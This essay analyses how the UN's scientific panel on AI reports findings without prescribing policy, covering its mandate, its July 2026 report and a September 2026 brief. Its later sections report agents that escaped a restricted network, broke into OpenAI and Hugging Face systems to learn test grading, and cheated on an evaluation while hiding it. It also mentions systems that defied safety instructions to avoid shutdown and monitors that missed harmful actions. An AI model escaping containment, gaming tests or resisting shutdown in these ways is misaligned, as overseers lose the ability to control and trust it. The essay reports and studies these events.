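# How a scientific panel on AI can tell governments that its findings call for action without setting standards

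## What the UN's AI panel may say, and why a warning is not a recommendation

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a group of 40 experts who review existing research on AI and report what it shows to the member states of the United Nations. They do not make rules. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

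UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it should help decision-makers without telling them what to decide. This becomes difficult when the experts find evidence of a serious harm that no existing rule covers. They may describe the harm, but they may not tell governments to pass a law against it. How can they make clear that a finding needs a response, and who decides what the response will be?

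### Findings, recommendations and standards

AI agents are systems that work through a task in many steps, such as finding and repairing a fault in software, with little human supervision. Companies often run monitoring software alongside them to catch harmful actions. Suppose the panel writes, "In tests, monitoring software missed some of the harmful actions that agents took." That is a finding, because it states what the evidence shows. Careful authors also say how uncertain a finding is, for instance because the tests covered only two kinds of agent. "Governments should make companies report monitoring failures" is a recommendation, because it states what someone should do. "No company may release an agent unless its monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions in an agreed test" is a standard, because it sets a rule or limit that products or conduct have to meet. The 95 per cent figure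 is invented, but a real standard needs a pass mark of that kind and a body with the authority to set it.

The panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Clearly, then, it may report the finding about monitoring but may not set the standard. The recommendation is harder to judge because it can look like a very small step from the finding.

A person can accept that monitoring of these agents can fail and still deny, without contradiction, that governments should regulate them. She may think the resulting harm trivial, expect companies to fix the problem themselves, or believe that a rule would cost more than it saved. To conclude that governments should regulate, she would need at least three more premises: that the failures lead to harm of a certain size and likelihood, that a rule would reduce that harm, and that the harm avoided matters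 more than the cost of the rule. Experts can investigate the first two. The third is a value premise about how much harm people should accept and who should bear it, so no test of monitoring software can establish it. David Hume made the general point in 1740, when he objected to writers who move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be.

A simple calculation shows how the decision to regulate depends on the value premise. Let *p*₀ be the yearly probability of a serious accident without a rule and *p*₁ the probability with it. Let *L* be how bad the accident would be and *C* the cost of the rule, on a common scale. On the simplest account of decisions under risk, the rule is worth having when (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* is greater than *C*. If experts estimate *p*₀ at 2 per cent and *p*₁ at 0.5 per cent, the rule is worth having when the accident would be more than about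 67 times as bad as the cost of the rule. A government that considers it 100 times as bad should therefore regulate, and one that considers it 50 times as bad should not, even though both accept the same finding and neither has made a scientific mistake.

For many AI risks, nobody can defend a figure like 2 per cent. At a session on 20 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that scientists may have clues about a risk without being certain of it, and that policymakers need to pay attention if the harm could be catastrophic. A warning is a finding about a possible harm, its severity and its uncertainty, addressed to people who could act on it. Telling policymakers to pay attention is itself a small recommendation, but it leaves open whether to legislate, fund research, wait or do nothing, and hardly any government would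 dispute the value judgement behind it.

Experts can go further than that without prescribing by stating the value premise as a condition, in the form "if the aim is X, the evidence shows that Y is necessary." For the agents, they might write, "If governments want a person to be able to stop an agent before it does serious damage, monitoring software alone is not enough." This is still a finding, because tests could refute it. Governments that share the aim learn from it that their current approach falls short, and others can accept it without changing anything.

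"If governments want X, Y is necessary" is a strong empirical claim, since it implies that no other route leads to X. Experts rarely have evidence about every route, so often they can defend only "Y would help" or "Z is not enough". Another problem is that whoever writes the condition also chooses the aim. A panel can reduce this problem by taking aims from governments, for example from resolution 79/325, which lists transparency, accountability and robust human oversight of AI systems among the subjects that governments should discuss. Listing a subject for discussion is weaker than adopting a goal, but it is a better source for the aim than the experts' own preferences.

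### Assessing a risk and managing it

The idea that one group should establish the facts about a risk and another should decide what to do about it has a well-known source in American chemical regulation. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a study Congress had requested on how agencies judged dangers such as cancer-causing chemicals. The committee defined risk assessment as using evidence to characterise the health effects of exposure to a hazard, and risk management as the choice among possible responses, in which officials weigh the assessment against engineering, economic, social and political concerns.

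The 1983 committee advised against putting assessors and regulators in separate institutions, although people often cite its study as a case for doing so. It wanted a clear conceptual distinction, so that a reader could see where the science ended and policy began, but it thought that assessors and regulators in one agency needed to talk to each other. The UN arrangement separates the two more sharply than the committee proposed, because the panel as a body is outside the governments that might act on its work. Its members serve in a personal capacity, although some have a background in government or international organisations, according to the UN's *Panel Members* page.

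*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke, describes several roles that scientists can take in policy debates. An issue advocate argues for one course of action. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out the range of options, with the evidence on each, and leaves the choice to others. For the agents, an honest broker might compare four responses: leaving monitoring to companies, requiring reports of failures, requiring independent tests, and forbidding some uses. Pielke also warned of "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists claim to report only facts while pressing for a particular policy. "The evidence demands regulation" is an example, because it leaves its value premise unstated.

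Pielke did not think the honest broker was the right role in every situation. When a tornado is heading for a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so information about its path settles what they should do. More information settles very little when people disagree about basic values, as they do about abortion. AI policy contains both sorts of question. If nobody rejects an aim, such as preventing an AI agent from shutting down a hospital, then telling governments "if you want this, you need to do that" works in practice almost like a recommendation, and experts can say it with a clear conscience.

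It is unclear whether the UN panel may act as an honest broker in Pielke's sense, by setting out policy options. The UN General Assembly asked for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, a list that does not include policy options. During the negotiations, the International Chamber of Commerce suggested in ICC (2025), its response to the first full draft, that the panel also identify "proposed solutions", but governments did not adopt the wording. Still, research on how well a safeguard works is research about risks, and the panel's members seem to read their task broadly. Their preliminary report of July 2026 included a section on management, governance and reliability, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

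Critics of separating findings from recommendations argue that value judgements come in before anyone recommends anything. If forty experts spend their year on AI agents, they are not spending it on biased hiring software, and governments will take that choice as a sign of what matters. Wording also involves a choice, since "monitoring can fail" and "monitoring catches most harmful actions" may describe the same test. At the February session Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, observed that a forecast in which AI eliminates jobs suggests a universal basic income, while a forecast in which AI changes jobs suggests retraining. On this argument, whoever classifies the change is already steering policy. The philosopher Richard Rudner went further in 1953, arguing that even a bare finding contains a value judgement, because a scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough before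 accepting any hypothesis, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

The negotiators and lobbyists in New York evidently believed that the topics assigned to the panel would have consequences. The first full draft gave the panel the task of identifying "model biases", meaning systematic unfairness or error in AI systems. ICC, a business group, asked what the phrase meant, proposed wording without it, and wanted a reference to intellectual property. The final text mentions neither model biases nor intellectual property, though nothing in the record links the deletion of "model biases" to ICC's letter.

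The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a good reply to Rudner's part of the argument in 1956. He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and let the decision-maker judge how probable is probable enough. His reply does not cover the choice of what to study, which defenders of the separation should concede is a value choice. But others can correct that choice in the open, which makes it different from deciding what to do. Experts can publish their reasons for choosing a topic, present rival framings side by side, and take suggestions from outside. A reader who dislikes the framing still has the evidence and can reframe it. The objection therefore shows that an assessment is not free of values, but it does not remove the difference between a finding and a recommendation. This defense of the separation depends on outsiders having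 some way to influence what the experts study, and the resolution offers little on this.

### The three channels in resolution 79/325

The panel has three ways of reaching governments.

| Channel | Who starts it | Who receives it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual summary report | The panel, as a standing duty | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Once a year |
| Thematic brief | The panel, when its members see a need | No named recipient | No stated limit |
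| Update on the panel's work | The panel, through its co-chairs | The General Assembly in plenary session | Up to twice a year |

A thematic brief is a short report on one issue. The UN's *FAQ* describes these briefs as covering "issues of concern", but that phrase is not in the resolution, which leaves the choice of subject entirely to the panel. The briefs are therefore the only channel whose timing and topic the panel's members control. However, governments asked for one annual report "including thematic briefs", which taken literally makes the briefs part of that report. The panel has read the wording more generously. In September 2026, two months after its preliminary report, it issued a brief on a single incident. The literal reading is still a reason for caution, because it would mean that the briefs must also be non-prescriptive.

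The stated purpose of the updates to the General Assembly is "to hear views" in a dialogue between governments and the co-chairs, so they are also the one formal occasion when governments can tell the panel what they would like it to examine. No clause allows a government to require the panel to answer a question, and the panel cannot call an urgent meeting.

The panel's annual report goes to the Global Dialogue, a yearly conference of up to two days that is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary. Because the panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue has no regulatory powers, the decision on any finding that needs a rule rests with individual governments,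 or with whatever other body they choose to use.

The resolution does not oblige governments to answer a report, brief or update, or to explain why they have not acted. The closest it comes is requiring each Dialogue to include a presentation of the annual report. The UN General Assembly also "encourages" UN agencies to consider the panel's contributions, but only in their work helping countries build AI capacity. Before the UN reviews its digital agreements in 2027, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance, taking account of earlier Dialogue summaries and contributions from other stakeholders. The paragraph of the resolution on these consultations does not mention the panel's reports, so the surest way for a finding to reach them is for a Dialogue's co-chairs to include it in their summary. The Center on International Cooperation's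 *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the new co-chairs use the panel's work as a scientific compass, but they don't have to.

Two limits on subject matter apply to all three channels. First, the panel reviews existing research and has no power to demand data from companies, so it can only warn about what others have found and made available. Second, the resolution covers AI only in the non-military domain, yet many systems have both military and civilian uses. Global Partners Digital raised this difficulty during the talks in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a civil society critique of the drafts. An agent that can break into computer networks may serve a criminal, a company testing its own defences, or an army. The panel can presumably report on the criminal and the company, but the resolution includes no test for telling military uses from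 non-military ones.

### Independence, and who judges whether the panel has overstepped

Because the panel cannot compel governments to act, its warnings depend on being believed, so its membership rules matter. The Secretary-General proposed the 40 members after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and throughout their term. Civil society groups had requested continuing disclosure in Article 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025).

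Requiring experts to disclose conflicts of interest is a weaker safeguard than excluding those who have them. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a plan from the University of Oxford, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed barring people with current ties to industry or government from the panel's main expert committee. The General Assembly did not go that far, and the panel includes Joelle Barral, an executive at the AI company Google DeepMind. A week after the panel's preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it left unresolved how the panel's independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated".

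The panel is, however, unusually independent of governments. The UN does not have to approve its findings, and no committee of states edits its text. Morse and colleagues had proposed a council of 40 member states that could amend the annual report by a two-thirds majority and would have to approve it. They reasoned that governments that support a report will publicise it and use it. The final arrangement gives up that support so that the panel can report faster and no government can water down its warnings. Governments may therefore find it easier to treat a report as somebody else's opinion.

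The resolution also doesn't define "non-prescriptive" or put anyone in charge of interpreting it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, it also contains no process for writing the panel's rules of procedure, a task that the equivalent bodies for climate and biodiversity assign to a plenary of member states. The panel's members therefore decide in their day-to-day work how far a sentence may go toward recommending action. Governments have slower ways to object. They can decline to reappoint members after three years or withhold voluntary funding, and they may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at the General Assembly's 82nd session in 2027. These options give the panel a reason to be careful in its early publications, whatever "non-prescriptive" means exactly.

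### What the negotiators changed in 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, and over successive drafts governments removed much of what would have made the panel a warning body. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which the two countries issued on 28 February, proposed that the panel scan for future developments and offer "early warnings" on rapidly evolving AI technologies. The first full draft, of 19 March, dropped the early warnings but kept a demand for "timely and responsive outputs, including one annual report", which made the annual report one output among several. By June the assessments amounted to one annual report, with briefs inside it, and the words "timely" and "responsive" were gone.

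The UN's second revised draft (2025), of 4 June, also added the requirement to be non-prescriptive. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, from a project that follows digital policy for civil society, confirms that the previous version had called only for a "policy-relevant" report. The public record does not show which governments wanted the addition. The UN's covering letter (2025) for the draft attributes the changes in general terms to edits from member states and to compromises that the two lead countries devised.

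Governments also changed their plans for who would hear from the panel. A draft of May 2025 would have created a Plenary on AI, a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The June version removed the plenary and left a single annual exchange with the General Assembly. Three weeks later, the UN's third revised draft (2025) changed this to "up to twice per year", which remained in later versions. Early drafts had also let participants in the Dialogue send the panel suggestions for its work, but that provision did not return. As a standing body devoted to AI, the plenary would have been the natural place for a government to respond to a warning or explain why it had not.

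The rules on independence, by contrast, became stricter. The second revised draft encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, and the third required it. The third also barred UN employees, limited the number of members from one country and explicitly restricted the panel's scope to non-military AI.

The planned political outcome of the process changed from draft to draft. The second revised draft provided only for a chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the UN's digital agreements. The third, of 24 June, provided for government consultations on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. The UN's fourth revised draft (2025), of 17 July, reduced this to a negotiated declaration, and the adopted text provides only for consultations on "common understandings". The resolution was contentious during the negotiations, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI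 Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

Early warnings came back in a different document, the UN's *FAQ*, which calls the panel a "global early-warning system and evidence engine". The General Assembly never gave it that function in writing. The panel can warn governments through thematic briefs, which its members can issue whenever they think it necessary. No fixed criteria determine when they must, although several researchers have since proposed some. In remarks on 21 September 2026 that appear in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Bengio argued against relying on loud warnings, because people who disagree can shout just as loudly. He also distinguished between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

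## The preliminary report of July 2026: urgency in a general assessment

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its members first met in March. Between then and the launch, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members wrote the text "in about a month and a half", according to the United Nations' speech-recognition transcript. The report's newest figures date from May.

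UN staff helped write the report. Three editors from United Nations University took instructions on substance from the panel, and nine officials from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office, served as rapporteurs. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, contributed money or services.

In the disclaimer, the members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Ressa made a stronger claim to reporters, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on". The two descriptions cannot both be exact. Under the disclaimer, a sentence that three members rejected could still appear without being marked. The panel also gave no scale for its confidence in each finding. A minister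 who reads about losing control of AI agents therefore cannot tell whether all 40 experts endorse a sentence or only most of them.

### The evidence dilemma

The panel's main argument for urgency is the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence for major decisions about AI, but the technology changes so fast that the evidence may arrive too late to be useful. The argument appears in the executive summary and again at the start of section 3.7, on management, governance and reliability. In that section, the panel credits the argument to the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Bengio chairs.

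Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. Bengio told reporters that such studies take a year or two, during which AI systems become more capable. The panel reads the difference between the two countries as a sign that institutions matter, but a government deciding today whether to pay for retraining cannot know which pattern its country will follow.

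The dilemma alone does not show that governments should act now. Suppose that a harm is real with probability *q*, and that a rule costing *C* would prevent it. Waiting a year would settle whether the harm is real. If it is, the delay does irreversible damage *D*, and the government then adopts the rule anyway. Acting now costs *C*, while waiting leads to an average loss of *q* × (*C* + *D*). Acting now is therefore better when *q* × *D* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*. If the harm has a 10 per cent chance of being real, acting now is better only when the damage from a year's delay is more than nine times the cost of the rule. The panel did not estimate any of these quantities.

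A sceptic can object that the same reasoning would justify regulating almost any technology that somebody fears, because evidence always trails invention. Early rules can also be mistaken, and a rule that protects established companies may be hard to repeal. The panel's partial answer is that capabilities outpace regulation to an unusual degree and that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible". That is a reason to think *D* is large, but it would be more persuasive if the panel had said which mistakes it meant.

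Governments can also shorten the delay, and the panel lists ways to do it: harder tests, methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, including reports of serious incidents. It concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". Ressa was bleaker, telling reporters that the panel cannot resolve the dilemma and calls it the defining condition of AI governance. The difference matters because a government can fund better evidence without first deciding whether AI needs strict rules.

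### Findings, conditions and near-recommendations

The panel's most alarming finding about agents is that there are "no scientific guarantees" that they will not violate instructions, and that cases in which they already do so are accumulating. The lack of guarantees is a weak reason for alarm on its own, since engineers cannot give one for most complex software either, and the panel neither defines a guarantee nor reports a rate of violations. The accumulating cases are a stronger reason. In laboratory tests, AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. A regulator who relies on tests before release has reason to worry, because the tests may fail for the most dangerous systems.

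More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from legislation to company codes of ethics, and the panel finds them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and "insufficient". But it acknowledges in its section on evidence gaps that evidence of their real-world effectiveness "remains thin". The panel can therefore show that the instruments are untested and leave some areas uncovered, but it has much less support for saying that they fail.

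The table sorts some of the report's wording by how much it asks of governments.

| Wording in the report | Kind | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" | Finding | A proven method of control would refute it |
| Governance instruments "rarely measure real-world effectiveness" | Finding | A survey of the instruments could check it |
| Without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" | Conditional | Names the missing safeguard and leaves the choice open |
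| Full benefits with minimal risks require "good governance" | Conditional | Everyone shares the aim, and the means are undefined |
| Action on shared standards "could mitigate risks" | Conditional | Claims a possible benefit, not a necessity |
| "an urgent need for standards" | Close to a recommendation | Does not specify which standards or who should set them |
| Agentic AI "demands action" | Close to a recommendation | Asks for a response without choosing one |
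| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | Recommendation in all but name | Selects a type of policy |

The condition about good governance has almost no content, because "good governance" could mean licensing, subsidies or leaving companies alone, and so no government has to change anything in response. The sentence about developer goodwill is much better because the panel explains that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems and that government experts mainly receive the data that companies choose to share. The panel then points to the independent testing of medicines and aircraft. A government may still decide to rely on goodwill after reading this, but it will know that it is doing so.

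Phrases such as "are needed" do not say who should act, so the panel avoids formally instructing governments. But they leave little doubt about what the panel wants without stating the value judgement behind it, which is close to what Pielke called stealth advocacy. The panel also wrote that a Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres "may help" countries pool resources, and that a UN platform for talks with AI developers is "one promising option". Both policy options would favour the UN, which created the panel.

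The stronger sentences in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* are mostly in the body, and the executive summary is milder. The report's web page offers the summary in six languages but the full text only in English and French. An official who works in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore gets only the summary, which lacks the passage in which agentic AI "demands action".

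The executive summary also omits the panel's uncertainty about the scale of biological risk. It lists biotechnology among the fields where AI "may allow" novices to do harm, in a sentence that also covers fraud and disinformation. The panel explains only in section 4 that the extent of the danger from engineered diseases is poorly understood, even though studies show that AI is lowering the expertise required. It adds that military aspects of chemical and biological misuse fall outside its mandate.

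The panel handled a specific danger better in a box on Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Within a few weeks of testing, advanced models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Defenders can use this ability to find and repair flaws, but attackers could use it too. The panel concluded that questions about access to these models and the disclosure of flaws are "increasingly becoming matters of international policy". That wording tells governments which two subjects need their attention without telling them what to decide, and the panel could have used similar wording for agents.

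### "Do not wait"

Guterres opened the launch in New York by saying that one lesson of the report was that governments and their citizens will lose influence over the result if AI keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. "So my message to governments is simple," he continued. "Do not wait." According to the official text of his remarks, he then left the floor to Bengio and Ressa "in full respect for the Panel's independence" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). In a United Nations (2026) press release, he also urged all leaders to act together and "without delay".

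The report contains neither "do not wait" nor "the cost of waiting is rising". Getting from the evidence dilemma to "do not wait" requires judging that delay would do more harm than a premature rule. A Secretary-General is free to make that judgement in public, and governments can then reject his advice without rejecting the science. This works less well when he credits the judgement to the panel. He did so in the press release by making "the cost of waiting is rising" part of the report's message, although the panel did not estimate that cost.

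Reporters pressed the co-chairs to go further. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why they had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the UN's climate panel had spent years describing the science and "it didn't work". Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different things and that mixing them distorts the truth. He added that many scientists, including himself and Ressa, take part in policy debates outside the panel. The risk of distortion is a good reason for the panel not to make recommendations, but it does not address the reporter's worry that governments may ignore a report that only describes the science.

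Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", although the Global Dialogue has no power to prescribe anything. She also went beyond the report on disinformation when she said, "You don't police individual pieces of content." The panel wrote that governance should "not only" target content moderation, and that rules should cover the systems used to persuade people as well as what those systems produce. Her remark rules out content regulation that the report allows.

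In a separate joint message, the co-chairs expressed deep concern about the race for competitive advantage, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. In the press release, Ressa called the risks to societies, security and the human species "too high", which is a judgement about acceptable risk. The co-chairs can speak more strongly in statements like these than all 40 panel members can together, but few readers will distinguish such statements from the panel's findings.

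UN communications staff stated some findings more firmly than the panel had. Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, an article on the UN's news site, wrote that the report "finds" that stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards "are needed". The panel came close to this when it wrote of an urgent need for standards and called structured talks between developers, governments and scientists "critical", but it said only that coordinated international action on shared standards "could mitigate risks". Dickinson also misreported more than 40 types of governance instrument as more than 40 frameworks and guidelines. UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) quoted Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying that the realities in the report were now "independently verified", but the panel reviews existing research and does not repeat the studies. Gill also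 coordinates the panel's secretariat, so he was not speaking as an outsider.

Press accounts varied in how carefully they separated the panel's statements from Guterres's. NBC Namibia correctly reported that Guterres urged governments to move quickly. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) attributed to the panel the view that "the moment to act is now" and that the window for effective oversight may soon close. The panel wrote in its report that the window to establish shared evidence standards and coordinate oversight "remains open". A reader might infer from the evidence dilemma that the window will close, but the panel gave no deadline in that sentence.

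### The Geneva Dialogue, 6 and 7 July

The Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, hoped it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. He was presumably referring to the 1945 San Francisco conference that produced the UN Charter. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled the panel's report for one hour on the first morning, between the opening ceremony and the ministers' speeches.

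*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described how governments differed in their approach to the meeting. The United States took part at working level, and Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Roberto Viola, for the European Commission, stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The panel had also used the phrase "race to the bottom", but it is common in trade and regulation, so Viola may not have taken it from the report.

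Secretary-General Guterres made most of the concrete proposals. He called for a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030, and controls on autonomous weapons. The panel had given evidence on child safety and energy use, but it set no date for renewable power, and military AI lies outside its mandate. The programme was therefore his own, though it built partly on the panel's evidence.

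The chairs' summary of the Dialogue lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The first includes the point that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This is close to the panel's finding that the AI divide is about the capacity to influence how AI develops as well as access to it. The panel's report may have shaped this wording, but it is very unlikely to be the reason governments made capacity a priority. The organisers had already collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

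The accounts by CADE, Tanner and colleagues, and the UN Innovation Network record no government commitment that cites the report. CADE's list of recurring themes covers capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation, but not the control of agents, on which the panel used its most urgent language. At a Brookings Institution forum on 23 July, according to Tanner and colleagues, some participants credited the report with extending the UN's discussion from capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. They also noticed that the panel has a three-year term while the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in 2027, so the panel could outlast the meeting that receives its reports.

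In setting out its next steps, the panel promised to take the outcomes of the Dialogue into account and said it was ready for "new tasks as set by Member States". This offer was voluntary, since the resolution gives governments no right to set tasks. It could make the panel's work more useful to governments but somewhat weaken the independence that allows the panel to choose its own subjects. The panel also planned thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments.

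### Criticism of the report

The Manushya Foundation, a civil society organisation, called the panel redundant because UNESCO and ITU already cover the same ground. The panel had already argued in its report that other assessments are limited to particular regions or sectors or lack continuity, and that no other standing UN body has a mandate to assess AI regularly. Participants at the Brookings forum, however, saw a shared set of issues in this report and the International AI Safety Report. But even if the findings are familiar, agreement among experts from 37 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, may persuade governments that would distrust a narrower group.

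But the report's breadth left readers to choose its main message themselves. In under 60 pages, the panel covered maths tutoring in Türkiye, mistranslated medical advice in Tigrinya, energy use, deepfakes and the control of agents, without ranking them. In The Next Web, *UN's first global AI science panel* gave the report's "central worry" as concentration, while *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* gave its "central claim" as a gap between capabilities and scientific understanding. On its web page, the panel gives a third message, the "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. If the executive summary had opened with that warning, governments would have known which finding the panel most wanted them to address.

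McNeil's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026) criticises the UN more than the panel. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) criticises the report itself, but approves of one line that attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". The report's wording gives his criticism some support. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, as though nobody had trained them. Elsewhere it is clear that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. The wording matters because a government that wants to reduce sycophancy has to know that companies can train their models differently.

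## The thematic brief of September 2026: a report on a single incident

Less than three months after its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dated 21 September 2026. The brief assesses a single incident, in which AI agents at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel uses "misalignment" for cases in which a capable system works steadily towards a goal that conflicts with what its users intend.

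Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training agents in cybersecurity and testing their skills under reduced safeguards. The company meant them to work separately inside a restricted network, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how the test was graded. They also cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period examined, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), which reprints a UN News story.

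### Sixty-two days from disclosure to brief

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and announced this the next day. Common Dreams, an American news site, quoted an expert who asked what more evidence anyone needed that catastrophic risk from AI was real.

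Detailed evidence came later, on 26 August, when OpenAI published its full report after working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. The same day, two American non-profits, METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published an independent investigation. The panel's brief followed 26 days later.

Others had warned governments before the panel did. On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's announcement, the American think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that there was "no guarantee the next incident ends the same way". The panel reached much the same conclusion 56 days later.

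| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents broke into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 27 July | CNAS publishes its warning | 6 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish detailed reports | 36 |
| 21 September | The panel publishes its brief | 62 |
| 16 October | Three US agencies publish practices for such incidents | 87 |

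Because the panel worked more slowly than CNAS, it could draw on METR's investigation and both companies' accounts, while CNAS had only the first announcement. A finding from 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly is also harder for a government to dismiss as an American view than one from a think tank in Washington. The panel has no power to demand data, so it could hardly have written a detailed assessment before 26 August. But if it had kept the matter for the annual report to the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027, governments would have waited more than nine months.

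### How the panel signalled concern

The panel published this brief before any of the three it had announced in July, and named two companies in the title. Governments could see from the change of order that the members considered the matter pressing. They could infer the same from the date, 21 September, which was the Monday of the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when heads of state and government come to New York. The panel cannot call an urgent meeting, but it can publish when its audience is already gathered. It also offered members for interviews throughout the week.

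The brief separated the events of the summer from what might happen with more capable agents. It defined loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or shutting down an autonomous system. People did stop the OpenAI agents, so the incident was at most a partial and temporary loss of control. Because of this separation, a sceptical official can accept the account of the incident and still doubt the extrapolation to more capable agents.

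The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It wrote that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible, that others think them highly unlikely, and that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". It was honest not to invent a number, but governments still have to decide whether to act. By the previous section's account of the evidence dilemma, acting now is better when the probability of harm is above a break-even point, which falls as the damage from delay grows relative to the cost of a rule. If the damage would be 99 times the cost, that point is 1 per cent. An expert who calls extinction "highly unlikely" might mean 2 per cent, which would still justify acting, or one in a million, which would not. A summary of how widely the experts' estimates differ would have shown officials whether the experts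 disagreed about what to do or only about the probability, even if nobody could defend a single figure.

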